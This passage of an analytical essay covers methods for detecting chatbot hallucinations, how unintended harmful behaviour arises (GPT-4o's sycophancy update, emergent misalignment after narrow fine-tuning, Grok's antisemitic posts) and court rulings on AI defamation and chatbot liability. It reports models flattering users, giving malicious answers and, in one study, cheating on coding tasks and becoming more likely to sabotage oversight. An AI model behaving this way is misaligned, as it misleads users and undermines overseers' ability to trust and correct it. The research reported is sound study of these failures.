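Suppose a model generates ten answers to the question of when a little-known bridge opened. Six give 1931, three give 1934 and one gives 1928. The entropy is 0.6 × 0.51 + 0.3 × 1.20 + 0.1 × 2.30, or about 0.90. If all ten answers give 1931, that year's share is 1, and since ln 1 = 0, the entropy is 0.

| Ten answers to the same question | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
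| All the same and right | 0 |
| All the same and wrong | 0 |
| Groups of 6, 3 and 1 | 0.90 |
| All different | 2.30 |

As the first two rows show, this measure misses consistent mistakes, as the agreement check does. Farquhar and colleagues say their method catches only arbitrary errors, which they call confabulations. It can also flag correct answers. When a model answered a question about a television service sometimes with "1998" and sometimes with "1 October 1998", the method flagged a correct reply because it had put the two answers in separate groups.

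Researchers usually score detectors by AUROC, which measures how often a detector rates a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy averaged 0.79, compared with 0.69 for a measure that treated each wording as a different answer, regardless of meaning. The models tested, such as LLaMA 2, are now old.

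When false answers are rare, most of a detector's warnings can be wrong even if it catches most of the false answers. Suppose 100 answers in 10,000 are false, and a detector catches 80 of them but also flags a fifth of the true answers. It will issue 2,060 warnings, and 1,980 of them will be wrong. Users would soon learn to ignore it. The same detector would be much more useful on questions where a third of the answers are false, because two-thirds of its warnings would be right.

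Since 2024, developers have had a published method for identifying many invented answers as unreliable, which requires generating about ten extra answers each time and comparing them. Deployers can use the simple version too, because it needs only the model's replies. If a company uses a model on high-stakes questions and never compares its answers, it has a weak defence in claiming that nobody could have known an answer was doubtful. That defence is stronger when the model repeats the same falsehood consistently. Farquhar and colleagues inferred that arbitrary errors made up a large share of the mistakes in the models they tested. If most of the remaining errors in newer models are consistent, comparing answers would catch fewer of them.

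### How a model comes to answer or decline

Another approach is to look inside the model for signs that it lacks the answer. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic admitted that "we don't understand how models do most of the things they do", but it had made progress on this question.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. They built a more readable approximation of it out of "features", patterns of activity that they labelled by looking at the text that activated them. Then they changed the strength of some features in the real model to see whether its answers changed as expected.

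When the researchers asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude apologised and said it had no definitive record of him. A group of "can't answer" features was active, and this group seems to be active by default whenever someone asks the assistant a question. When they asked about the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for familiar names and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" group, and Claude replied "Basketball".

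The experiments mostly supported this. Boosting the "known answer" features in the Batkin question made Claude name an apparently random sport, and sometimes chess. Weakening them in the Jordan question sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical". However, boosting the "unknown name" features was not enough to make Claude decline the Jordan question. The changes also had to be very large to have interesting effects. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism, and report that their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try.

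The researchers then examined a real hallucination. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude named a famous paper that he did not write. Some of the familiar-name features were weakly active and were inhibiting the "can't answer" group, even though Claude lacked the fact it needed to answer. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, Claude declined to answer. It declined without this intervention when asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who co-wrote the paper.

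This suggests that developers should check for false outputs about people who are famous enough for the model to recognise but not famous enough for it to have learned much about them. Local politicians, minor celebrities and working academics probably fall into this group. Developers can test questions about them without understanding the model's internals.

But the "can't answer" signal depends on more than whether the model knows the answer. In later work on the Transformer Circuits Thread, a site for Anthropic's interpretability research, asking the model to play a child strengthened an "I don't know" feature even though the model could normally answer the question.

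### Neurons and probes linked to hallucination

Other researchers train a detector on a model's internal activity. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied the individual units, or neurons, of six open-weight models as the models answered trivia questions. Using fewer than one neuron in 1,000, their detectors predicted with 70 to 84 per cent accuracy whether an answer was false, compared with 56 to 68 per cent for the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

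A detector trained on trivia questions also worked on biomedical ones, with 66 to 76 per cent accuracy. Its accuracy varied far more on questions about things that don't exist, such as an invented medicine. It was 97 per cent accurate for one Llama model but only 43 per cent accurate for a smaller one, which is worse than chance.

Gao and colleagues also turned these neurons up and down. Turning them up generally made the models more willing to accept false premises, drop a right answer when a user objected, and follow harmful instructions. The researchers therefore think the neurons reflect a general tendency to comply, and that made-up answers are one result of it. The neurons already predicted made-up answers in the base models, which suggests that the tendency begins in pretraining.

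Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the work on two small models with stricter checks. Detection still worked, with an AUROC in the better model of 0.97 on biomedical questions and 0.81 on trivia, but only 0.63 on questions people had typed into Google. Even the high figures may overstate how well the method works. The researchers trained the detector on questions that the model got right in all ten attempts or in none, leaving out the hard cases in between. They also counted refusals as wrong answers, so the detector may partly have been detecting refusals.

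The evidence for a small set of "hallucination neurons" was weaker. No neuron appeared in the sets for all three kinds of question, and 19 of the 22 neurons selected for one model closely tracked others that the method had not selected. Switching off the selected neurons slightly lowered accuracy, by 2.4 percentage points in one test and 0.9 in the other, so developers can't yet be faulted for leaving them on.

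Detectors that use more of the model's internal activity, usually called probes, can score extremely well on familiar material. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports AUROCs of at least 0.997 on one test and between 0.90 and 0.93 on a harder one. The trouble starts when the questions or the model change:

- In *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026), probes trained on two sets of questions did poorly on a third.
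- *Grounding Probes* (2026) trained probes on one collection and tried them on another. They scored 0.84 to 0.94 on question answering but only 0.64 to 0.70 on summaries, although the training data had included summaries.
- *CHORD* (2026) moved detectors between three models of similar size, and their accuracy fell almost to chance.

Probes may be getting better at transferring to new questions. *TriLens* (2026) averaged 0.85 on question sets it hadn't trained on, compared with 0.74 and 0.68 for two older probes, and never fell below 0.79. These were standard test sets, though, and real users ask about many other things.

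For now, a probe's high score on a public test is poor evidence that a developer could have spotted a particular false answer in an ordinary conversation. It does show that a model's internal activity often contains useful information. If the model is closed, only its developer can read that activity, not a deployer or user, and the developer would have to train a new probe for each new model.

A convincing test of a probe would use a current commercial model and real conversations on subjects absent from the probe's training data. It would include falsehoods that the model repeats every time, and count false alarms as well as correct detections. If a probe detected most of the false accusations in that test with few false alarms, a developer that chose not to use one could no longer claim that a false answer was indistinguishable from a true one when the model gave it.

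## How harmful behaviour arises that developers did not intend

Even a perfect detector of false statements would miss many harmful answers. In spring 2025, a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated going hungry. The reply included the line "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger", which Bloomberg reported and *The User Is Always… a Genius!* quotes. Nobody could fact-check that sentence, but it might do real harm to someone who was ill. Some false answers, such as the invented meanings of PGGB, may hurt hardly anyone.

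A developer has to test for harm separately, by considering what an answer might lead people to do. This is difficult when nobody knows which behaviour to look for, which can happen when a developer changes a model for one purpose and the change also affects its other behaviour.

### Rewarding what users like

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, or inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that, besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

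The last stage of OpenAI's post-training uses several reward signals, which score replies on criteria such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. OpenAI chooses the signals and their weights. This update combined several changes intended to make better use of user feedback, stored memory and newer data. One added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

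A small change in weights can be enough. Suppose a user asks about a poor business plan. The main signal gives a candid reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. These are the combined scores in this invented example:

| Weight on users' ratings | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.3 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

Once the weight passes one-third, training favours flattery, even though nobody at the company wanted it.

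OpenAI's standard tests of the new model generally looked good, and a small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. But that trial relied on measures such as thumbs-up ratings, so it missed much the same problems as the new reward. None of the tests OpenAI ran before release specifically measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for a while. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the favourable results and released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

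By Sunday 27 April, GPT‑4o's sycophancy was clear. Late that night, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company promised to add sycophancy tests, to let bad behaviour block a release even when the metrics looked good, and to sometimes test new versions with volunteers before release.

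Withdrawing one update didn't end sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans did, even when the actions involved deception or breaking the law. If humans approved of 40 actions out of 100, the models would approve of about 60. In experiments with 2,405 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic model made participants less willing to take responsibility.

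*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) cites one study in which models switched from their first answer to the user's in 58.2 per cent of cases, and another in which they agreed with users' false claims 63.7 per cent of the time on average. As its title indicates, sycophancy also differs between a model's chat website and its interface for programmers, so outsiders who test only the latter may get a misleading picture of what ordinary users see. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found no substantial trend towards more flattery or agreement in newer models.

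Rewards based on users' approval aren't the only cause. Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues trained models to sound warmer, and found that this "can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy", in the words of their paper's title, which *Pander Score* (2026) cites. The effect was stronger when users expressed vulnerability, according to *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026). (Raters' approval may also have encouraged invented citations, though Naboulsi's experiment left that unproven.)

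### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that training a model to do one bad thing could make it behave badly in general. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model further on a small set of examples. These were 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained security flaws. The users in these examples hadn't asked for flaws, and the answers didn't mention them.

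The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release on the version of the study published in *Nature*. It also gave harmful or malicious answers to a selected set of questions unrelated to code about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 0 per cent for the original GPT-4o. When asked for philosophical thoughts, for example, it suggested that AI should enslave humans. Betley and colleagues called this effect emergent misalignment.

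They also ran two controls, described in *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code, but the user asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class on security. Neither control made the model broadly misaligned. Since the second control used the same insecure code, the code alone didn't cause the effect.

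Later work by Dubiński and colleagues qualified that result. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the teaching examples and found almost no harmful answers to ordinary questions. When they worded the same questions like the training requests, with a mention of preparing materials for a class, 7.1 per cent of the answers were harmful. For GPT-4o, the figure was only 0.3 per cent.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI also got similar results without code, by training models on wrong advice about health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o responded to a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. Training on correct advice about the same subjects didn't have this effect. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misalignment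 rates of 27 to 35 per cent after narrow training in medicine, finance or sport.

These researchers deliberately used bad data, which a careful developer would try to avoid. Wang and colleagues studied models that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks and found no broad misalignment, though the models became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. The more realistic danger is a small amount of bad data among a lot of good data. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90 per cent of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to fewer than 0.4 per cent of ordinary questions. But with only 20 per cent insecure code, it gave harmful answers to 22.3 per cent of them when the instructions told it to format its answer as a piece of code.

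### The persona explanation

Wang and colleagues explain emergent misalignment in terms of personas. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate many kinds of writers and characters, including malicious ones. Post-training then teaches it to reply usually as a helpful assistant. On this account, training on bad answers makes the model more likely to reply as a malicious character on any subject, rather than just teaching it to write bad code.

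Guessing who wrote a piece of code gives a rough idea of why the stated purpose matters. Suppose 99 programmers in 100 are helpful and would slip in a security flaw once in 1,000 tasks, while the other one is malicious and would do so half the time. If a flaw appears that nobody asked for, the probability that the malicious programmer wrote it is

(0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 0.83

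The probability would stay at 0.01 if a teacher had asked for the flaw and both kinds of programmer would have agreed. Training doesn't perform this calculation, but it may have a similar effect.

*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) offers some support for this. The researchers added the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to every training example. When later tested without that instruction, the model gave far fewer harmful answers than one trained on the same examples alone. The researchers suggest that the instruction already accounted for the malice in the examples, so training changed the assistant's general character less.

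Further evidence comes from the models' internal activity. Wang and colleagues found a pattern in GPT-4o that they labelled a "toxic persona". Strengthening it produced harmful answers in the original model, and weakening it suppressed them in the fine-tuned ones. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar experiments on four open-weight models. In one, Gemma 3 27B, strengthening a single pattern linked to requests for an "evil" assistant made 62 per cent of answers harmful, compared with at most 35 per cent after fine-tuning. Strengthening randomly chosen patterns had almost no effect.

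Other results fit less well. Vetter and colleagues found that the patterns that fine-tuning strengthened most were not the ones that best produced harmful answers. They also searched a million web documents for text that strongly activated the harmful patterns, and found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents didn't reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on machine-written questions and answers with the same content did. Having such a character in the text is evidently not enough, and the question-and-answer form or the machine-written phrasing must matter too.

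Tan and colleagues also produced some misalignment with examples that expressed unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. They suggest that the model still picks up malign intent from these answers. That could be true, but the persona explanation becomes hard to disprove if even unpopular tastes count as signs of malice.

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, raise a simpler possibility, that training on any sufficiently odd data erodes a model's earlier safety training. When they fine-tuned a small Llama model on unpopular tastes, 5.9 per cent of its coherent answers were harmful. When Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model of the same size on subtly harmful advice, the harmful share was 23 to 27 per cent, compared with at most 0.4 per cent for good advice. Erosion therefore seems to be at most part of the explanation, although the two teams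 scored answers differently, which can change the results a lot. Gupta and colleagues rescored one set of answers with different automated graders and cut-offs, and the harmful share ranged from 3.7 to 12.9 per cent.

A stronger test of the persona explanation would be to block the suspected patterns during fine-tuning. If the model still learned to write insecure code but stayed harmless otherwise, those patterns would very likely be how the misbehaviour spreads. If it became broadly harmful anyway, the explanation would be wrong or seriously incomplete.

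### Instructions added after training

A company can also change a chatbot's behaviour without retraining it. Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to people who tag it on the social network X. On 8 July 2025 it praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted antisemitic stereotypes. It also claimed that a woman in a video was celebrating the deaths of children in recent floods in Texas, and tagged an X account as hers. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) found what appeared to be the same video online from 2021, and the account seemed to have no connection with her. Grok repeated a neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in one hour, according to the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), which Senator Hickenlooper's office published.

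xAI (2025) traced the posts to a software update at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July. The update added a set of old instructions to the text that Grok received with each request. The company then tested the instructions separately and identified three as the main causes. They told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", that it should reflect the tone and context of the post, and that it should reply like a human and keep things engaging. When a thread already contained hate speech, these lines led Grok to match it instead of refusing. xAI switched the bot off at 3:13 pm the next day, after about 16 hours.

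News reports pointed to a different change. Over the preceding weekend, xAI had told Grok in its published instructions not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if there was good evidence for them. NPR reported that the behaviour appeared to stem from this line, which xAI removed on 8 July. PolitiFact noted that the hateful posts followed the change. Both changes may have contributed, but xAI's statement included no figures that would let outsiders separate their effects. Musk said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", but Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that some posts contained unprompted Nazi references.

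xAI also said that the cause was independent of the underlying language model. The company did make the faulty change outside the model, but the same instruction can affect two models very differently. Dubiński and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 instructions worded almost exactly like two of the lines xAI blamed, and then asked it ordinary questions. The unmodified model didn't give harmful answers. Versions fine-tuned on insecure code, with an instruction to be evil attached during training, gave them at especially high rates. The experiment didn't include threads full of extremist posts, so it can't show how GPT-4.1 would have behaved in Grok's place. It does show that a developer has to test an instruction together with the model that will receive it.

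xAI described extensive testing before its releases, including attempts to provoke bad behaviour and simulations of the kinds of people who use X. It didn't explain whether the update of 7 July had gone through those tests. Afterwards, it checked the repair by simulating the threads that had set Grok off. It could have run a similar test beforehand, because hostile threads are common on X.

### What the developers could have foreseen

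| Case | What the developer chose | What it could have tested | What it learned only afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Reward signals and weights, and release despite testers' doubts | Whether replies flattered users or endorsed bad plans | How the model affected people in ordinary use |
| Fine-tuning on insecure code | Examples with no stated purpose | Answers to unrelated questions, with and without hints of code | That harm could spread to unrelated subjects |
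| Grok | Instructions about tone, and the software that added them | Replies in threads with extremist posts | That old instructions were active, and which lines mattered |

Emergent misalignment is the strongest candidate for a harm that was unforeseeable when researchers first observed it. Wang and colleagues call it surprising because "producing insecure code" is so different from "being generally evil". A company that fine-tuned a model for programming in 2024 and accidentally included many insecure examples should have checked the code, but it would have had no obvious reason to ask the model about enslaving humans. It could have foreseen that harm only under a description as broad as "some side effect of training".

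Now that the research has been published, a company that fine-tunes a model can put the researchers' questions to it before release, at little cost. The hard part was knowing what to ask, and Dubiński and colleagues have published that. Since April 2026, companies have also had reason to word some of the questions like their own training data. If 7.1 per cent of the answers were harmful, as in the teaching experiment, a sample of 50 would have about a 97 per cent chance of containing at least one harmful answer. Developers may eventually get earlier warnings too. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity before narrow training could help predict how harmful its answers to particular questions would be afterwards.

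This reply has limits. A small firm that fine-tunes a model through OpenAI's service may never have heard of emergent misalignment, but OpenAI has published research on it, so it seems fair to expect more of OpenAI, including a warning to its customers. Publication also doesn't settle how similar a new case must be to count as a repeat. A paper on insecure code gave developers reason to worry about bad medical advice in training data, but little reason to worry about odd musical tastes, at least until Tan and colleagues reported that result.

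The other two cases were much less surprising. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) summarises research from 2023 and 2024, which had already shown that language models repeat users' preferred answers and copy their mistakes. OpenAI couldn't have predicted how strong the combined effect of several changes would be, but it knew about this kind of behaviour and didn't test for it. The company said it "should've paid closer attention" to the testers who had noticed something wrong.

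xAI had even more warning. In 2016, users had baited Microsoft's chatbot Tay into praising Hitler within a day of its release. In May 2025, only two months before the antisemitic posts, Grok had repeatedly brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to its instructions and promised safeguards so that employees couldn't alter them without a review, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that he wasn't surprised by the July posts. The company may not have known that its update would revive old instructions, but it knew that a change of instructions could make Grok post hateful material.

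The same question arises for agents that act on other computer systems. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California has since sued OpenAI over the attack.

OpenAI says it can't predict every issue and that real-world use helps it spot subtle ones. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) similarly describes monitoring Grok's public conversations and responding quickly to risks. Monitoring is reasonable for behaviour nobody could have anticipated, but it detects harm only after users have encountered it. Developers can limit how many users are affected by releasing an update to a few volunteers first, checking for more than whether they like it, and keeping the old version ready. After OpenAI began releasing the sycophantic GPT-4o update, it took about five days to restore the old version for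 everyone. Even if the sycophancy had been impossible to foresee, people could still have judged the company on how many users it exposed and how quickly it acted.

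## How courts and legislatures assign liability

Withdrawing a bad update limits the harm but does not compensate the people it hurt. People who want money, a correction or an order to stop have to go to court. Most rulings so far concern false statements, and judges have based them on laws much older than chatbots. Few of these rulings come from senior courts, and some only allow a case to continue.

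Many of these cases are about defamation. In the US, a judge can end such a case before trial in two ways. On a motion to dismiss, the judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides whether they amount to a valid claim. If the case continues, the two sides gather evidence from each other in a stage called discovery. The judge may then grant summary judgment if the evidence leaves nothing for a jury to decide.

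### Whether a warning protects the developer

In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit by the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun-rights group on whose board he sat. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) describes what happened. ChatGPT accurately summarised the passages Riehl pasted in. When he gave it a link to the document, it replied that it couldn't open links. He kept trying, and it produced a summary in which the lawsuit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling the foundation's money. The real lawsuit was against Washington state's attorney general and made no accusations against Walters. Riehl knew within an hour and a half that the summary was false, but Walters still sued OpenAI.

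A Georgia court refused to dismiss the case in January 2024, but in May 2025 it granted OpenAI summary judgment on three independent grounds.

The court first found that no reasonable reader in Riehl's position would have taken the answer as fact. ChatGPT had told him that it couldn't read the document and that its knowledge stopped at a certain date. OpenAI's terms of use warned of errors, Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT made things up, and he hadn't believed this answer. Walters had argued that warnings shouldn't be enough. Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025) quotes a brief in which he compared OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who admits that a story may be untrue and then tells it anyway. The objection is fair, since such gossip can still ruin someone. But the court didn't have to answer it for every reader, because the only reader in this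 case was Riehl, who knew that ChatGPT could be wrong.

The second ground was that Walters had not shown fault. He had to show at least negligence, which for a publisher means taking less care than a reasonable publisher with similar skill and experience would. He offered no evidence of what that care would be, and he didn't rebut OpenAI's expert, who called the company's efforts to reduce errors industry-leading. He mainly argued that releasing a chatbot known to hallucinate was negligent in itself. The court replied that this would be strict liability, because OpenAI would have to pay for every mistake however careful it had been.

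Walters's loss is a setback for those who, like Rane and Abungu, base developers' responsibility on the kinds of error they can foresee. OpenAI foresaw that ChatGPT would invent things, since it warned people about it, but Walters also needed to name a precaution that OpenAI should have taken and didn't. A later plaintiff might do better by having an expert testify about known methods of reducing such errors, such as comparing several answers to the same question, and what they would have cost.

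*ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, is dismissive of Walters's case but criticizes judging OpenAI by its own industry's standards. The company is so dominant that it more or less sets those standards, so it will probably always meet them, while smaller developers may not.

The third ground was that Walters had lost nothing, as he admitted under questioning. He also hadn't asked OpenAI for a retraction, which Georgia law requires before a plaintiff can claim punitive damages.

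Lambert (2025), in *Defamation in the AI Age*, points out that this is the view of one trial court on facts that are unlikely to recur. He asks what would happen if many people received the false answer, if they believed it, or if the victim had told the company about it. The next case raises all three questions.

### Whether a falsehood nobody intended can involve "actual malice"

In the US, a public figure who sues for defamation must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. When the defendant is a company, the plaintiff must show that the people there who were responsible for the publication had that state of mind. This test looks impossible for a public figure defamed by a chatbot to meet, because no employee wrote the statement or knew that it would appear.

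The activist Robby Starbuck sued Google in Delaware in October 2025 over 22 statements that he says its AI products made about him between August and October that year. They included accusations of sexual assault and claims that he had been convicted of violating a restraining order and had pleaded guilty after shooting a man in the leg. Google doesn't contend that any of the statements is true. It asked the court to dismiss the case, and the judge refused on 24 July 2026 (Adams, 2026, *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*).

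Starbuck addresses the problem of intent by arguing that he had told Google about the falsehoods. In December 2023 he complained on X, tagging the company and its chief executive, that its chatbot Bard was spreading falsehoods about him. An employee corresponded with him, then wrote in February 2024 that she had been unable to help and had resigned. He complained publicly again that month. He also sent Google letters on 31 July and 12 August 2025, and its legal department received both before the first of the 22 statements appeared.

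Neither side gave the letters to the court, so Adams didn't know exactly what they contained. But Adams thought it possible that they listed the same false statements, that they reached the people who police the AI's output, and that those people did nothing. Evidence of that could support a finding of actual malice. Google objected that the letters had gone to lawyers instead of engineers, and that Starbuck hadn't explained how it could have fixed the problem. Adams noted that managing an AI product is "certainly a team effort" and left both points for later.

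If this theory succeeds, Google could be liable even though the model's output is unpredictable. It would be enough that someone responsible knew the system kept producing a particular falsehood about Starbuck and let it continue, even if nobody at Google predicted the wording of any answer. Google's question about how to fix the problem will still matter, because engineers can't simply delete one false accusation from a model's weights. They can filter answers that combine Starbuck's name with certain crimes, or have the chatbot decline questions about him, but users would also lose some true answers.

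Starbuck's other evidence is weaker. He says Google's AI admitted that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users, and that it had a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Google replied that he was calling the AI a habitual liar while relying on its word, and that he had obtained the admissions with manipulative prompts. Adams refused to assume the prompts were manipulative at this stage, because under Delaware's rules a plaintiff's version of events only has to be possible. But the chatbot probably made the number up unless Google had given it access to usage records, and it's hard to see how it could have examined its own design. The admissions are unlikely to count for much once there is better evidence.

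The argument about prompts could help Google more after discovery. If the false statements appeared only when Starbuck or his supporters pushed for them, he may struggle to show that anyone else received them. But two people approached him about such claims in 2025, and one seemed to believe he had joined the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. His lawyer acknowledged at the hearing that the case would eventually need their names.

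Google relied heavily on *Walters*. Adams distinguished it because the Georgia court had ruled after discovery, with evidence of what warnings Riehl saw, while there was no such evidence yet about Google's users. Delaware law also doesn't require proof that a reader believed the statement. Since evidence about the warnings could still emerge, they may protect Google later in the case.

The ruling doesn't decide whether Google is liable or whether an AI's output can be defamatory. Google conceded the second point, but only for this motion. Walters also got past this stage, but later lost. Claims Journal (2026) reports that Starbuck had already sued Meta because its chatbot falsely stated that he took part in the Capitol attack. They settled in August 2025, so that case produced no ruling on either question.

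Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company with about 200 employees, may have a stronger case than Walters or Starbuck. According to PPC Land, it noticed in late 2024 that customers were cancelling contracts. Former customers said Google searches had led them to believe that the state's attorney general had sued the company over deceptive sales. No government had ever sued it. Wolf River therefore claims a measurable loss and readers who believed the falsehood, both of which Walters lacked. It sued Google in state court in March 2025, and the case then moved to federal court. Lambert reported that October that Wolf River's request to return the case to state court was still pending.

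### Stopping a false statement without proving fault

A victim who mainly wants the statement to stop may not have to prove that anyone was careless. On 28 May 2026 a regional court in Munich granted a publishing house and its subsidiary an interim injunction against Google over AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries that Google places above its search results (LG München I, 2026).

When someone typed the publisher's name, Google's autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam". The overview that followed opened with "Yes" and described subscription traps, bills based on phone calls that never happened, and frequent name changes. It had confused the publisher with other companies. The first source it listed, an article by a law firm, didn't mention the publisher.

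German law lets people demand that whoever caused an unlawful interference with their rights end it, even if that party was not at fault. Google argued that it only displays what other websites contain, and that a search engine has to act on such content only after someone reports an obvious violation. The court disagreed, because the overview contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. Google had introduced the AI, offered it to the public, and was the only one able to influence its algorithms, so the court treated the claims as Google's own. In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) considers the falsehood ordinary but the court's theory of liability unusual.

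Google also argued that users know they shouldn't trust AI blindly and can check the links. A similar argument had helped OpenAI in Georgia, but LG München I rejected it. The fact that readers could disprove a statement through further research doesn't normally excuse whoever made it. German courts already apply this rule to newspapers when readers look only at the front page. The court found that nothing in the overview suggested it might be unreliable, and added that a summary would be much less useful if readers had to check every link.

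The unpredictability of its algorithms counted against Google. By the time of the hearing, the overview had changed and warned readers not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company of a different name, so Google said there was no longer any risk. The court replied that Google had given no binding undertaking and that nobody could be sure its algorithms wouldn't produce the false claims again. Google now risks a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach of the order.

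The judges also identified a responsibility gap, though they didn't use the term. The linked websites hadn't made the false claims, so the publisher couldn't sue them. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, the victim of a less obvious one would have nobody to hold responsible. The judges closed the gap by treating the overview as Google's own statement, so they didn't have to decide whether a person at Google was to blame.

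The ruling awards no damages, for which German law generally requires intent or negligence. The publisher had complained to Google on 2 February and found a similar overview eight days later, so the court did not have to decide whether Google must check an overview before anyone complains. The judgment was not final, and Connor reported for Deutsche Welle that Google planned to appeal.

A Berlin court reached a different result four days later, in a case that SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026) compares with this one. A perfume brand objected to AI Overviews that named cheaper "scent twins" of its products and linked to the sellers. The court held that Google wasn't using the brand's trademarks as its own. The overviews had kept to what the search results contained, with a link for every statement. The two rulings don't conflict directly, because the Berlin case concerned trademark law, but SKW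 Schwarz concludes that a company is more likely to be liable for an overview the further it departs from its sources, as it does when the model hallucinates.

### Whether a business must keep its chatbot's promises

After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The airline's policy, on another page of the site, did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought tickets, and Air Canada refused him the lower fare.

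Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told a customer. In February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, rejected the argument. It said Air Canada was in effect treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which it called "a remarkable submission." The tribunal found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. It saw no reason why a customer should know that one page was accurate and another wasn't. It awarded the customer C$812.02, including interest and fees.

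The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation because the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and Moffatt had lost money by relying on it. It didn't hold that the chatbot had made a contract. The airline gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, and the exchange took place before ChatGPT's release, so the software may not have been a generative model. But the tribunal's reasoning doesn't depend on the technology, and German judges have since reasoned similarly.

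DLA Piper (2026) reports that a consumer organisation sued under Germany's law against misleading advertising after a clinic's chatbot called its doctors "specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery". The Higher Regional Court of Hamm held the two doctors who ran the company responsible, regardless of what data had gone into the chatbot, and rejected the argument that the chatbot was a third party. It allowed an appeal to Germany's highest civil court because the question was new.

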